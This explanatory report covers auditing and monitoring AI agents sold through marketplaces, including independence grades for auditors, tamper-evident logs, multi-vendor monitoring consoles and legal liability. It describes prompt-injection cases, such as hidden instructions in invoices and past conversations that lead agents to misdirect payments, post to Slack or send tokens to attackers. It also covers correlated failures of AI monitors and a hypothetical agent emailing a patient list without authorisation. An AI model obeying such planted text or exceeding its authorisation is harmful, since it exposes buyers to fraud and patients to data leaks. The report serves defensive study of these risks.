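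*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) tested this on something closer to an audit, using 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts with 150 planted errors. Claude Opus 4.6 apparently wrote all 30. Across the runs, two fresh reviews by the same model found between 30.0% and 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Claude and one by OpenAI's GPT-5.4 together found between 44.7% and 56.7%.

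Two GPT-5.4 reviews did almost as well as the mixed pair, so some of the gain may come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer. A cheaper Google model found 20% of the errors per review, compared with 27% for Claude reviewing its own work in a fresh session. An auditor who replaced a strong model with a weak one just to avoid using the same AI as the agent could therefore catch fewer errors.

An auditor that uses a different company's AI may still make the same mistakes as the agent. *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026) found that, in simulated financial markets, two strong models from different companies were more correlated than two weak ones from the same company. Hidden instructions that work on one company's model can also work on another's. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions that beat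 the most resistant of 13 models worked on the others 44% to 81% of the time.

An AI auditor may also score an agent too generously. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) used models to mark other models' answers. Each marking model tended to overrate models weaker than itself, especially ones from its own company or model family, because it marked wrong answers as correct when it would have given the same ones.

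### Records that nobody can quietly rewrite

Even an auditor with completely different technology can be wrong if the records are false. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) points out that the party whose activity a log covers usually writes the log. If the seller hosts the invoice agent and the agent pays a fraudster, one of the seller's employees could delete the record of the payment before the audit.

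A tamper-evident log makes such a deletion detectable. The software computes a hash of each record, a short fingerprint that changes if even one character of the record does. It then hashes the fingerprints in pairs and repeats this with the results until only one is left, called the root. The seller signs the root and regularly sends it to an outside witness. If someone later edits or deletes a payment record, the recalculated root won't match the witness's copy.

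To check one payment, the auditor needs only its record and a few fingerprints on the path to the root. *Right to History* (2026) cites research showing that a proof for a log of 80 million events takes up only 3 kilobytes. Public logs of website security certificates already use this method.

Such a log can't prove that the agent recorded everything. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes this kind of log for AI agents, explicitly excludes completeness from its goals. *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System* (2026) explains that a signature is of limited use unless outsiders know whose key made it and can inspect the log.

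Figuera proposes that the service receiving an agent's request sign a receipt and publish it, encrypted, to a log that outside witnesses check. For the invoice agent, that service could be the hospital's bank. A receipt with no matching entry in the agent's log would show that a payment record is missing. An ordinary bank statement already partly serves this purpose, because the seller can't alter the bank's copy.

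Separate evidence also makes it harder to fool several checks at once, but *Correlated Failures of AI Approval Monitors* (2026) finds that published designs rarely give different monitors different sources. The hospital could have one check read the invoice and another compare the account number with a supplier list that the invoice's sender can't edit.

### The three scales

Ghanem's rubric, slightly simplified, looks like this:

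| Grade | Who controls the auditor? | What technology do they share? | Who could alter the evidence unnoticed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators review themselves | Same model version, instructions, safeguards, tools and hosting | The agent, which supplies its own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | Different model version, but shared tools, safeguards or hosting | The operator or provider, which keeps the logs |
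| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party hires and pays | Different model family, vendor and tools; at most a shared cloud | Nobody after the log is sealed, but the provider could invent records beforehand |
| 3 | An auditor that a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared AI component, plus fixed checks on an independent data source | Only someone who breaks the protected hardware or proof system |

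For grade 3 evidence, the agent can run inside a protected part of a processor that certifies which program produced each record. This certification doesn't prove that the agent behaved correctly.

If either side won't say what technology it uses, the technology grade can't exceed 1 because, as Ghanem writes, "unknown is not independent." The evidence grade is that of the weakest record the opinion depends on. A named person must issue the opinion, even if AI did much of the work. Ghanem suggests a minimum of 1 on every scale for low-risk agents and 2 for high-risk ones, but calls these thresholds provisional.

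### An audit of a procurement agent

Ghanem applies the rubric to an agent much like the hospital's, except that it checks invoices without paying them. It compares each invoice with the purchase order and delivery receipt, then flags exceptions. Its possible faults include obeying a hidden instruction in a supplier's note to ignore an exception, and missing a duplicate invoice with changed payee details. An employee might also rewrite the exception log.

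Under self-review, the agent writes a monthly report on its own exceptions. If it obeyed the hidden instruction, the exception never appears in the report.

Under internal audit, the company's audit team runs a second agent that uses the same model family and connectors, and relies on the provider's logs. The supplier's note may fool this agent too, and the team cannot tell whether anyone has rewritten the logs.

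The external audit firm uses another vendor's model and an ordinary program that compares the three documents by fixed rules, so a note cannot make the program ignore a duplicate. The procurement agent runs on protected hardware and signs its actions into a witnessed log, so any rewriting of the log would be detectable.

Ghanem then models the chance that each audit finds and reports a fault the agent has missed. The table includes three further combinations.

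| Audit | Grades: control, technology, evidence | Overall grade | Hidden instruction | Duplicate invoice | Rewritten log |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-review | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Internal team, agent's model family | 1, 0, 1 | 0 | 5.9% | 5.9% | 0% |
| Outside firm, agent's model family | 2, 0, 2 | 0 | 8.9% | 8.9% | 90.0% |
| Internal team, different technology | 1, 3, 3 | 1 | 51.6% | 60.0% | 60.0% |
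| Suggested minimum for high risk | 2, 2, 2 | 2 | 45.8% | 45.8% | 90.0% |
| Outside firm, different technology | 2, 3, 3 | 2 | 77.3% | 90.0% | 90.0% |

None of these percentages is a measurement. They follow from numbers that Ghanem chose, and changing those numbers can change the results a lot.

Suppose 1,000 supplier notes contain hidden instructions and the agent misses 100 of them. Ghanem assumes that an auditor using the same technology misses 90 of those 100 for the same reason. The auditor catches nearly all of the other ten, or 9.9 on average. Ghanem also assumes that an internal team reports only 60% of what it finds, which comes to 5.9, or 5.9% of the agent's misses. An outside firm reports 90%, which comes to 8.9. If the auditor uses different technology, only five of the 100 misses have a shared cause, so the auditor catches about 86 and an outside firm reports 77.

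The model's zero credit for self-review is also an assumption. Agents do catch some of their own mistakes. *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) found that ten agents almost always checked their work and repaired about half of the errors that their checks correctly exposed, but many errors survived. *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (2026) found that in 71 (28.5%) of the failed engineering calculations it examined, the agent's test shared an unverified assumption or error with the work it was testing. For example, one AI model misread a property of a material, then wrote a test that expected the wrong answer.

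Ghanem varied the two assumptions behind the 5.9% figure and got results from 2.0% to 15.7%. The external audit's figure fell from 77.3% to 45.8% under the assumption that the fixed program helped only with duplicate invoices.

Even the first range may be too pessimistic, because it assumes that auditors with the same technology miss nearly the same faults. If the correlation were 0.36, as *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* found for models from the same family, the internal team would find about 35% of the hidden instructions. However, that study used different tasks, and two identical copies with the same instructions are probably more alike than two different models from the same family.

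The assumed correlation also affects what a hospital should pay for. In Ghanem's table, an internal team with different technology is nearly six times as likely to surface a hidden instruction as an outside firm using the agent's model family. If the correlations were 0.36 within a family and 0.26 across families, with reporting rates unchanged, the outside firm would be more likely to surface it, at 52% versus 40% for the internal team.

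The correlation between auditors' errors in agent audits is unknown. To measure it, Ghanem proposes planting known faults in test agents and having panels of auditors that share different amounts of technology look for them. Some panels would need at least three auditors to show whether additional auditors keep finding new faults or miss the same ones.

### Is the lowest grade a fair summary?

Ghanem argues for using the lowest grade because someone who wants an undeserved clean report needs only one weak point, such as a captured auditor, a shared blind spot or an editable log. For example, a regulator might appoint an auditor that uses entirely different technology from the agent's but sees only the provider's logs. Its grades of 3, 3 and 1 would average 2.3, which looks respectable, but it could not detect a rewritten log. Across all 64 possible combinations of grades, the average overstated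 the model's worst-case result in 92% of cases, while the lowest grade did so in 27%.

But using the lowest grade as the overall grade can rank audits in the wrong order. The internal team with different technology gets an overall 1, yet it is more likely to find a hidden instruction than the suggested high-risk minimum, which gets a 2. Among audits with an overall grade of 1, the worst-case chance of finding a hidden instruction ranges from 0% to 51.6%. A step from 1 to 2 on one scale isn't necessarily worth the same as a step on another, and splitting a level in two would change some overall grades even if the audits stayed the same.

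The weak-point argument also depends on someone trying to cheat. If the invoice agent misreads dates, nobody is exploiting a weak point, and an auditor with different technology may find the problem even from ordinary logs.

The model doesn't penalize false alarms either, so an auditor who flags every invoice would look excellent. A high grade for independence doesn't show that the auditor asked useful questions. The lowest grade is therefore better as a warning than as a ranking. An audit report should give all three grades, as Ghanem's protocol requires, along with any measured miss and false alarm rates for the auditor.

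### Grading the operator, the hospital and the certifier

The grades below come from applying the rubric independently to the invoice agent, as Ghanem doesn't grade agent marketplaces. They would change with the details of each review.

| Reviewer | Control | Technology | Evidence | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator reviewing a seller's agent | 2 | At most 1 | 1 | At most 1 |
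| Hospital checking payments with a fixed program | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Certifier that the seller pays | 2 | At most 1 | 1 | At most 1 |

The operator gets a 2 for control because it is a separate company and the seller often pays for the review. If it reviewed its own agent, it would get a 1 at best. Its technology grade depends on what the reviewers use. If Google tested a Gemini agent with the same version of Gemini on the same platform, the grade could be 0. If an operator doesn't disclose its testing model, the grade can't exceed 1. Salesforce's human testers may not use the same AI model as an agent, but they test the agent on Salesforce's platform. The operator's own logs earn a 1 for evidence.

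The hospital's technology grade assumes that the hospital uses a simple program to compare each payment on the bank statement with an approved supplier list. The program shares no AI with the agent and doesn't read the seller's records. It wouldn't detect that a genuine supplier had charged for goods that never arrived, but this gap doesn't make it less independent.

The hospital gets a 1 for control because its staff work for the hospital, which chose and runs the agent. This seems harsh, since the hospital loses money when the agent fails and the rubric gives no credit for that. The hospital also gets a 1 for evidence if its opinion depends on the seller's logs. Bank statements are stronger evidence of where the money went, even without a tamper-evident log.

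A certifier such as AIUC also gets a 2 for control, because it is separate from the seller but the seller pays it. Its technology grade is at most 1 unless it and the seller both disclose their models and tools. A tester's own record of how the agent responded would probably earn a 1 for evidence, while a seller's written description of its safeguards would earn a 0.

### What higher grades cost

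Adding a second or third AI reviewer is cheap. In *Who Guards the Benchmarks?*, auditing 50 tasks cost between $0.53 and $5.98 per model, or less than $30 for all five models. Checking the reviewers' findings costs far more, as it does with the marketplace scanners. In Song's experiment, only 28% to 35% of the findings from other companies' models matched a planted error, although some of the rest may also have been real errors. Comparing account numbers by a fixed rule is much cheaper, and a hidden instruction can't change the result.

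A tamper-evident log needn't slow the agent down noticeably. The target in *Agent Flight Recorder* is less than a millisecond per event. The log is harder to organise, because the seller has to sign its records and an outside party has to keep the root hashes. The bank would also have to adopt the system to provide receipts.

Durable records also create a privacy problem, since an invoice for a prosthesis may name the patient. Ghanem recommends limiting tamper-evidence to the records the auditor's opinion depends on. The witness needs to keep only the root, so it doesn't have to see the invoice.

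Grade 3 evidence needs protected hardware or a cryptographic proof of what the model did, and Ghanem says such proofs aren't ready for the largest models. The hospital probably doesn't need grade 3 evidence unless it suspects the seller would invent records before sealing them. Grade 2 evidence is enough for every fault in the procurement model.

Auditors with a grade 3 for control are very rare, according to Ghanem. In the model, replacing the outside firm with one that a regulator appoints raises the chance of finding a hidden instruction from 77.3% to 85.9%, with no change in technology.

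The easiest improvement would be for the certificate to name the models and tools that the agent and the auditor used. If the auditor's came from different vendors than the agent's, and the two shared at most a cloud provider, the technology grade could rise from 1 to 2 without another test.

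## Who can monitor agents from several vendors at once?

The institution that buys the agents is best placed to monitor several vendors' agents at once, because they all have to access its systems to do their work. But most monitoring tools come from companies that also sell agents, and there is still no agreed way to warn buyers when an agent turns out to be dangerous.

Suppose the hospital gets its invoice agent from Google's marketplace and a scheduling agent from Salesforce's. The scheduling agent books fittings for artificial limbs and saves a list of patients in a shared folder so the accounts department can check deliveries against appointments. Later, the invoice agent disputes a bill and emails the supplier every file about the order, including the list, which names patients unconnected to the dispute.

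The scheduling agent's log shows a file saved inside the hospital, and the invoice agent's log shows an email to an approved supplier. Neither entry looks wrong on its own. Someone would need both logs to see that patient data had left the hospital, and each operator has at most one of them.

### Harmless alone, harmful together

Researchers have studied this problem most closely in skills. *Benign in Isolation, Harmful in Composition* (2026) describes three ways in which harmless skills can combine to cause harm. In capability flow, one skill supplies what another needs to do damage, as with the patient list. In trust transfer, one skill's favourable assessment makes another's risky action look legitimate. A skill that rates suppliers might call a fraudster "low risk", and the invoice agent might then skip its usual checks. In authorisation confusion, an agent mistakes advice for permission.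 It might read a note that a payment "appears documented" and, two steps later, treat the payment as approved.

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Skills Collide*, estimated how common risky pairs of skills are on ClawHub. They searched 1,520 skills for signs of eight abilities, such as reading files or sending data over the network, and defined ten dangerous combinations of those abilities. Of these skills, 651 had no dangerous combination on their own, but 22.25% of the 211,575 possible pairs of those 651 skills had at least one.

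Most of these flags were false alarms, since a skill that mentions a file may never read one. A human reviewer, assisted by two AI models, checked 200 flags and found that about 18% described a real risk, with a margin of error from 11% to 27%. With a further assumption about how the flags overlap, about 4% of all the pairs would be risky. At that rate, an agent with ten such skills would have about two risky pairs out of 45, and an agent with 20 would have about eight out of 190. These estimates are rough because people don't choose skills at random.

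A risky pair of skills doesn't always lead to harm. Wang and colleagues gave AI models selected pairs that together could download and run a program, then asked the models to do so. Claude Haiku 4.5 started in all 39 trials and completed both steps in 36. Claude Opus 4.7 stopped after the download, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused. In a separate comparison, models complied most often when they had no skills installed. Installed skills affect what an agent can do, but whether the agent does it depends on the model, so changing the model could make an old combination dangerous.

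In *Scan Before You Install*, Gandhi, Aviv and colleagues (2026) looked for stronger evidence. Their scanner traces how one skill's output could reach another, and a second check looks for supporting text in the skills' own files. They ran it on 1,587 skills from popular GitHub repositories, which form nearly 1.3 million possible pairs, and confirmed two dangerous pairs.

One pair combined a skill that searches an agent's past conversations with a skill that posts to Slack. The researchers planted a hidden instruction and a fake billing key in an old conversation. An agent that searched its history could find the instruction and post to Slack without permission. This happened in two of 12 runs with GPT-5.2-Codex and seven of 12 with GLM-5. In the other pair, a news-feed monitor could pass an attacker's web address to a diagnostic skill, which then sent an access token there. That attack worked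 in five of 12 runs with one model and six of 12 with the other. The scanner had found nothing wrong with any of the four skills individually.

Wang and colleagues' estimate implies about 8,600 risky pairs in their sample, so the two studies' results differ greatly. The studies used different collections of skills. Wang and colleagues also counted any pair that a reader would consider risky, while Gandhi and colleagues counted only pairs with a documented path from one skill to the other and a working attack. On a public set of test cases, Gandhi and colleagues' scanner caught 665 of 668 harmful combinations and wrongly flagged nine of 657 harmless ones, but nobody knows how many pairs it missed in real repositories.

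Such a scanner could help with the skills on an employee's computer. It would be much less useful for the invoice and scheduling agents if they ran on their sellers' servers, because the hospital couldn't scan their files and would have to watch what the agents do instead.

Agents may also start choosing their own skills. *Skill-Composer* (2026) presents a method that lets an agent assemble a set of skills from several marketplaces. The paper acknowledges that the method ignores security and that a set can mix skills no one has checked against a common standard. The user also can't see which skills were combined.

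### What a monitor needs

To catch the leaked patient list, a monitor would need something like the following record. The entries are invented.

| Time | Agent | Action | Item | Who authorised it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 09:02 | Scheduling agent | Saved file | Patient list 318 | Clinic manager, for use inside the hospital |
| 09:40 | Invoice agent | Read file | Patient list 318 | Accounts clerk, to settle a disputed bill |
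| 09:41 | Invoice agent | Sent email | Patient list 318, to supplier | Nobody |

Each agent needs its own lasting identity. If two agents log in through one shared account, the record shows only that the account saved a file and later sent it, not which agent did each. The identity also has to stay the same through updates, and the record must include which version and model was running. An agent may have one identity at Google and another at Microsoft, so someone has to keep track of which identities belong to the same agent.

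The entries also need a common format. One vendor might log "document created" with a file number, and another "attachment sent" with only a file name. If the invoice agent renamed the list before sending it, the monitor would be unable to match the two entries unless both logs used the same file number or a fingerprint of the contents. The vendors' clocks must agree, or the email may seem to have been sent before the file existed. The entries must also be hard to alter, which requires separate safeguards.

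The last column is the hardest to fill in. The hospital allowed the invoice agent to read the folder and to email suppliers, but that doesn't mean it allowed the agent to email the folder's contents to suppliers. Gandhi and colleagues make the same point about their Slack example. A useful record therefore states who approved a task and what the approval covered. VentureBeat reports a similar lesson from Workday, which sells personnel and finance software: a system has to identify the agent and the person who authorised it, and check the current state of the record the agent is trying to change.

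A record alone would reveal the leak only after the supplier had the list. To prevent the leak, the hospital needs a control point between the agents and the outside world that can hold an email while it checks a rule, such as "no file from the scheduling system leaves without a person's approval". The hospital also has to decide in advance whether a failure of the control point would block everything, including payments to the dialysis supplier, or let everything through, which would give an attacker a reason to make it fail.

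Finally, organisations have to share warnings and revocations with each other. Cancelling an agent's identity locks it out of every system that relies on that identity, but not out of a system where it uses its own stored password. The hospital needs a list of those passwords before an emergency.

Industry groups are working on some of these parts. Version 1.0 of A2A, a protocol for communication between agents, came out in March 2026, according to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026). In June, more than a dozen companies, including Google, Microsoft, Salesforce and ServiceNow, introduced Agentic Resource Discovery, a specification for how agents find and verify each other, according to Forkast. The specification is an open standard under the Linux Foundation. *From Skills and Tools to Portable Agent Plugins* (Kirschner, 2026) describes a common format for packaging skills and connectors together.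 *Agent Registry (AREG)* (van Bussel, 2026) proposes a vendor-neutral way to publish and look up agents, but it is one company's draft and has no formal standing.

Finding an agent and confirming who made it are useful, but the hospital would also need to know what the agent did with the patient list. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the shared infrastructure for agents in open environments, such as identity registries and reputation systems, as still largely immature.

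### Four products and what they see

Microsoft's Agent 365 covers the most named outside platforms of the products described here. In June 2026, a preview feature could import agents from Amazon Bedrock, Google Vertex AI, Salesforce Agentforce and Databricks Genie. An administrator had to press a button to start each update. By November, Microsoft was giving agents from 11 platforms their own identities in Entra, its system for managing logins, and expected to finish in December. The platforms include Anthropic, OpenAI, Oracle and SAP.

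For each connected agent, Agent 365 shows who owns it, where it came from and which tools it uses. On some platforms, it also shows what someone asked the agent to do, what it did, which other agents it called and whether it succeeded. Administrators can revoke an agent's access through its Entra identity. If the hospital's two agents ran on supported platforms, its IT staff could see both in one place, though perhaps not in enough detail to trace a single file.

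An agent that runs on its seller's own servers may not appear in a monitoring tool unless the seller builds the connection. In June, Microsoft listed 23 partners whose agents, or tools for building agents, had or were due to get such a connection, including five marked "coming soon".

The connections carry some risk. To import agents from Amazon Bedrock, Microsoft asked for a key with permission to run and delete agents as well as list them, so anyone who stole the key could do the same. Microsoft has since introduced connections that don't need a stored key, on platforms that support them.

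Google's Agent Gateway instead controls network traffic. According to Google Cloud's *Agent Gateway overview*, it sits between agents running on Google's agent platform and whatever they contact, and logs each interaction. By default, it blocks tools the customer hasn't registered and allows only traffic the customer has authorised. A rule can let an agent read from a tool but not write to it. Customers can also add policies against "toxic combinations of tools", which is close to what the hospital needs.

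The gateway can contact tools anywhere, but the agents it governs have to run on Google's platform or, with an extension listed in Google Cloud's *Govern your agents*, on certain other server clusters. Its rules can use the details of a request, such as which tool the agent is calling, only if the request uses MCP. If the scheduling agent ran on Salesforce's platform, the gateway might see its requests to tools on Google's cloud but not the rest of its work. Google made the gateway generally available by July 2026, according to *Google Cloud expands Gemini enterprise agent controls* (Mitchell, 2026).

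AI Control Tower, from the IT management software company ServiceNow, catalogues a company's models, agents and connectors, including those running on AWS, Azure, Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, according to Fortune (2026). IDM's *ServiceNow Extends AI Governance into Microsoft 365* reports that the tool can detect an agent exceeding its permissions and shut it down in real time. It can also review an agent's access whenever a vendor releases a new model version, which would help when the model changes but the agent's own version number doesn't.

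Techzine doubts that one console can monitor everything. Many vendors have told it that agents on other companies' platforms are very hard to monitor and manage because no standard exists for doing so. A catalogue entry can therefore provide anything from a complete activity log to little more than the agent's name.

Workday treats agents a little like employees. Its Agent System of Record lets a company register, activate and deactivate agents from Workday, its partners and other third parties, and Workday says its gateway can manage and meter their interactions. This suits an agent that changes personnel or finance records in Workday, but it shows less of what the agent does in another system, such as a hospital's appointment system.

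### Can a company fairly monitor its rivals' agents?

All four companies also offer their own agents. ServiceNow plans to sell some of its agents in Microsoft's marketplace, and its Control Tower connects to Agent 365. A console's owner could learn which rival agents customers use, how often they fail and what they cost. Microsoft's console now has a preview feature that shows where AI spending pays off, which would be as useful to someone selling a competing agent as it is to a hospital. A console could also rate a rival's errors as more serious than its owner's, perhaps only because the company knows its own agents better and has tuned the alarms to suit them.

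A vendor may have good reason to treat other companies' agents fairly in its console. A console that hid or mistreated them would be a poor product, and customers would notice if half their agents were missing. Bersin argues in *Workday Makes A Play To Manage Your AI Agents* that Workday benefits whichever agents customers choose, because they keep Workday as the platform that manages them. Customers can also compare a rival's agent with Workday's without worrying that the rival's will be harder to manage.

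But that strategy works best if customers find it hard to leave. ServiceNow offered its console free for a year, putting the value at $2 million. A hospital that spends the year connecting its agents to the console and writing its rules there will have a lot to redo if it moves. It should at least make sure it can export its logs and rules, and that the contract stops the console's owner from using data about rival agents to sell its own agents.

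The hospital can also end up with several consoles. If the finance department uses Workday's, IT uses Microsoft's and the cloud team uses Google's, the hospital again has several partial records.

### Three homes for the monitor

| Who runs it | What it can see | What it can stop | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marketplace operator, through its console | Its own agents in detail, others through connections | Agents whose identity or platform it controls | Sells competing agents |
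| Buyer, through its own gateway | All agent traffic that the buyer routes through it | Any action that has to pass through it | Needs staff and careful set-up |
| Neutral body | Published packages and reports from members | Nothing directly, unless members agree to act on its notices | No view inside the buyer's systems |

A hospital can monitor agents from several vendors at once by requiring every agent to go through a gateway it controls. The invoice agent may come from Google and the scheduling agent from Salesforce, but both have to reach the hospital's folders, email and finance system, so the hospital can use the gateway to record both in the same format and apply one rule to them. It doesn't have to build the gateway itself. It could rent one from a company that sells no agents, or use one of the products above with rules and logs under its own control.

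The gateway can't monitor what happens on a seller's servers. If the invoice agent sent the patient list there for processing, the hospital would see the file leave but not who read it. An agent can also bypass the gateway if someone, such as a clerk in a hurry, gives it a password for direct access.

Someone also has to respond to the alarms. Suppose 20 agents each take 1,000 actions a day and the rules flag 0.5% of them. At five minutes each, the resulting 100 alarms would take one person more than eight hours, a full working day. A hospital group might manage this. A small clinic couldn't, but it could hire an IT contractor that monitors many clinics. Agent 365 has a preview feature that lets a partner manage agents for several organisations from one place, although a contractor that uses it still depends on Microsoft.

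### A common marketplace run by a neutral party

In October 2026, Gandhi and colleagues proposed a common skill marketplace, similar to a mobile app store and run by a neutral party. They point out that ClawHub, NVIDIA and others already publish security information, but each covers only its own catalogue. A user who takes skills from three places has to consult three sources, and skills distributed elsewhere may have no checks. The proposed marketplace would apply the same screening criteria to every participating repository. It would show the findings, and what the checks had covered, next to users' ratings.

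Automated screening looks practical. In the study, the two AI-assisted stages took about two hours for 1,587 skills. At that speed, screening the 68,096 skills on ClawHub in July would take about three and a half days, or less with more computers. The scanner reported 59 problems, about one for every 27 skills, and independent analysts confirmed 53 of them. The same rate on ClawHub would produce about 2,500 reports, which one person could check in about four months at 15 minutes each. The number would probably be higher, since the study used popular repositories, but checking the reports would still take far less work than checking the false alarms from some existing scanners.

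Business agents would cost much more to review. Testing an invoice agent requires a test installation, invoices designed to trick it, and people who understand accounting. If each of 1,000 agents got the 600-hour review imagined earlier, at $90,000 each, the total would be $90 million, not counting reviews of updates. The proposal doesn't specify who would pay. If sellers paid, the reviewer would again depend on the companies it reviews, unless the money went into a common fund. Marketplace operators could contribute, but a company that advertises its own vetting has little reason to pay for a competing badge.

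The neutral party would also lack the private logs needed to detect harmful combinations. It could scan the invoice agent's package, if the seller supplied one, but it wouldn't know that the hospital also runs a scheduling agent or that both use the same folder. Gathering logs from every hospital would expose patients' names and attract thieves. Gandhi and colleagues accept that screening individual skills can't show that a user's combination is safe, and they recommend checks on the installed set and controls while it runs.

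Under the confidential reporting that the Joint Commission and CHAI recommend, hospitals could keep their logs and report only patterns, such as "version 4.2 of this invoice agent forwards files from shared folders". If ten hospitals reported the same pattern, the neutral body could ask the seller to investigate without itself seeing patients' names. It would have to check that the reports came from real buyers, since a competitor could invent them.

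Delay depends on the type of check. The scanner's AI review took a median of 5.3 seconds per skill, so it is realistic to screen every new version automatically. Human review could create a queue like FedRAMP's, with every participating marketplace waiting for the same staff. To avoid that wait, the neutral party could immediately publish the automated results, labeled as automated, and add the human findings later.

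Every marketplace would also share the common scanner's blind spots, and Gandhi and colleagues didn't test how well theirs withstands developers who try to evade it.

### Who hears when a marketplace removes an agent?

The fake Paperclip skills show how haphazard warnings can be. The warning came only because Zenity, an outside company, happened to be looking. Vercel and GitHub acted quickly once Zenity alerted them, but the skills had been harmful for three weeks by then.

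Suppose the invoice agent is for sale on both Google's and AWS's marketplaces, and Google removes it for obeying hidden instructions. The seller will know but has the least reason of anyone to tell AWS. Google could tell AWS but may worry about a lawsuit if it turns out to be wrong. A hospital that bought the agent through AWS might hear nothing. With a daily payment limit of $20,000, it could lose that much each day it isn't told. Forty such hospitals could lose a total of $800,000 a day.

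A shared notice could fix this without a common marketplace. It would identify the agent and the affected versions, describe the fault and the evidence for it, and go to every marketplace and registered buyer. It would need to explain why a product was removed, because marketplace operators also remove products over commercial disputes, such as unpaid fees. A neutral body could run this service cheaply, since it would pass on warnings without reviewing every agent or seeing any hospital's logs.

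Buyers would still have to decide how much of their response to a notice to automate. A mistaken or forged notice could do a lot of damage if it switched off the agent at every hospital at once. Digital signatures would make forgery harder. The response could also depend on what the agent does. The hospital might automatically stop the invoice agent from releasing payments, because staff can pay urgent bills by hand for a day. It would want a person to decide about the scheduling agent, because patients may already be on their way to appointments that are listed only in the agent's records.

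## Who is legally answerable when an approved agent causes harm?

If an approved agent pays a fraudster, the hospital that bought it will probably bear most of the loss. The seller's contract usually limits the seller's liability, the marketplace operator disclaims responsibility for other companies' products, and the certifier may have no contract with the hospital. Product liability law protects an injured patient more than an institution that has lost money.

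Suppose a forged invoice contains hidden instructions that make the invoice agent pay a fraudster its full daily limit of $20,000. The hospital checks its payments only once a month, so the fraudster collects $420,000 in 21 daily payments and disappears. The agent costs $100,000 a year. The marketplace operator had reviewed it, and an outside firm had certified it.

### Contracts with the seller and the operator

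The hospital's most obvious claim is against the seller. Contracts for business software commonly limit the seller's liability to the fees the customer paid in the previous year, which would leave the hospital at least $320,000 short. It might recover nothing, because such contracts also tend to exclude "consequential" losses, which follow only indirectly from a fault. The hospital would answer that a wrong payment is the most direct loss a payment agent can cause. Courts often refuse to apply these limits to fraud or deliberate wrongdoing, but a seller whose agent was tricked in a new way has probably been careless at worst.

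The seller may also blame someone else's software. Certinia, which sells finance software, excludes other firms' applications from the services its customer contract covers. If the hospital had connected another company's invoice scanner, and the scanner had passed on the hidden text, each seller could blame the other.

Marketplace operators promise less in their contracts than in their advertising. Salesforce launched AgentExchange as "the trusted marketplace" for its agents. But a Salesforce clause in *Third Party Providers*, Law Insider's collection of contract terms, disclaims any warranty for third-party products, even those Salesforce has designated "certified" or "validated", and makes any purchase "solely between You and such third-party provider". The clause predates AgentExchange, so a buyer would need to check its own contract. Microsoft, Google and AWS also generally leave the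 warranty for a third-party product to its seller. Free skills usually come with an open-source licence that disclaims every warranty, so whoever installs one may have nobody to sue.

The hospital could instead try to sue over the advertising. Courts tend to treat a word like "trusted" as vague praise. Google's "pre-vetted" and Microsoft's "rigorous validation" are easier to test, because a court can examine whether the company did the checks. If it did, the claim was true, even though the agent later failed. The hospital would also have to show that it relied on the claim, and in many contracts the buyer agrees that it relied on nothing outside the contract.

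Regulators don't need a contract to act on false claims. In 2014 the US Federal Trade Commission accused TRUSTe, which sold website privacy seals, of skipping more than 1,000 of the yearly rechecks it had advertised. TRUSTe paid $200,000 to settle. An operator that advertised yearly reviews and skipped them could face a similar case, but the hospital wouldn't necessarily receive any money from it.

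The seller makes promises to the operator. According to Salesforce, an addendum to its partner agreement governs AgentExchange listings. The hospital isn't a party to that agreement and usually couldn't enforce it. It would do better to get the important promises into its own contract, for example that it will run the certified version and that a higher liability limit applies to unauthorised payments.

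### Duties under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act gives duties to everyone in the supply chain, but most of these duties apply only to "high-risk" uses. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules* gives employment decisions, education, credit and insurance as examples. Paying invoices isn't a listed use, so the Act requires very little of the invoice agent's seller or the hospital.

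An agent that ranks job applicants would be high-risk. If the hospital bought one from the same marketplace, the main duties under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) would be as follows.

| Role in the Act | Who it would usually be | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Provider | Seller | Assess the agent before sale; state how accurate it is; give people a way to stop it; fix, disable or recall it if it breaks the rules |
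| Distributor | Possibly the marketplace operator | Check the required marking and documents; hold back an agent it has reason to think breaks the rules |
| Deployer | Hospital | Follow the instructions; assign competent people to oversee the agent; monitor it; suspend it and report any serious risk |

Providers and deployers must also keep any of the agent's logs they control for at least six months. Ghanem points out that the Act doesn't require anyone to make these logs tamper-evident.

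These rules would fill some of the gaps in voluntary schemes. For high-risk systems, the Act requires a way to pause the agent, which AIUC-1 leaves optional. A provider that finds a fault must also tell distributors and, where applicable, deployers, so the hospital would depend less on an outside researcher noticing it.

A distributor has to check paperwork and act on "the information in its possession", but it doesn't have to test anything. An operator that scans agents and collects complaints has more information, so it may have to act in cases where an operator that does neither would not. It is also unsettled when a marketplace operator counts as a distributor and when it merely hosts a listing.

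A company can take on a provider's duties without meaning to. An operator does so if it puts its own name on a seller's high-risk agent, and the hospital would do so if it bought a general office agent and used it to rank job applicants. The original seller would then have to share documents, known faults and technical access, unless it had clearly specified that customers must not turn the agent into a high-risk system. One sentence to that effect in the seller's terms could leave the hospital to meet a provider's duties without the seller's help.

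### When does the AI Act require an outside assessor?

For most listed uses, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. This procedure, which the European Union (2024) calls "internal control", does not involve a notified body, an outside assessor designated by a national authority. So the agent that ranks applicants could legally reach the market without independent examination.

Biometric systems, such as those that recognise faces, are the main exception among the listed uses. The European Commission's *Article 43* lets their providers choose between internal control and assessment by a notified body if they fully apply the recognised technical standards. Otherwise, they must use a notified body. For AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, the assessment follows the existing rules for those products. An agent that helps a doctor choose a drug dose might count as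 a medical device, so it might need outside assessment.

Ghanem gives assessment by a notified body the top grade for control of the auditor. That seems generous, since a provider can normally choose its notified body and pays for the work, an arrangement that gets only the second-highest grade on Ghanem's own scale.

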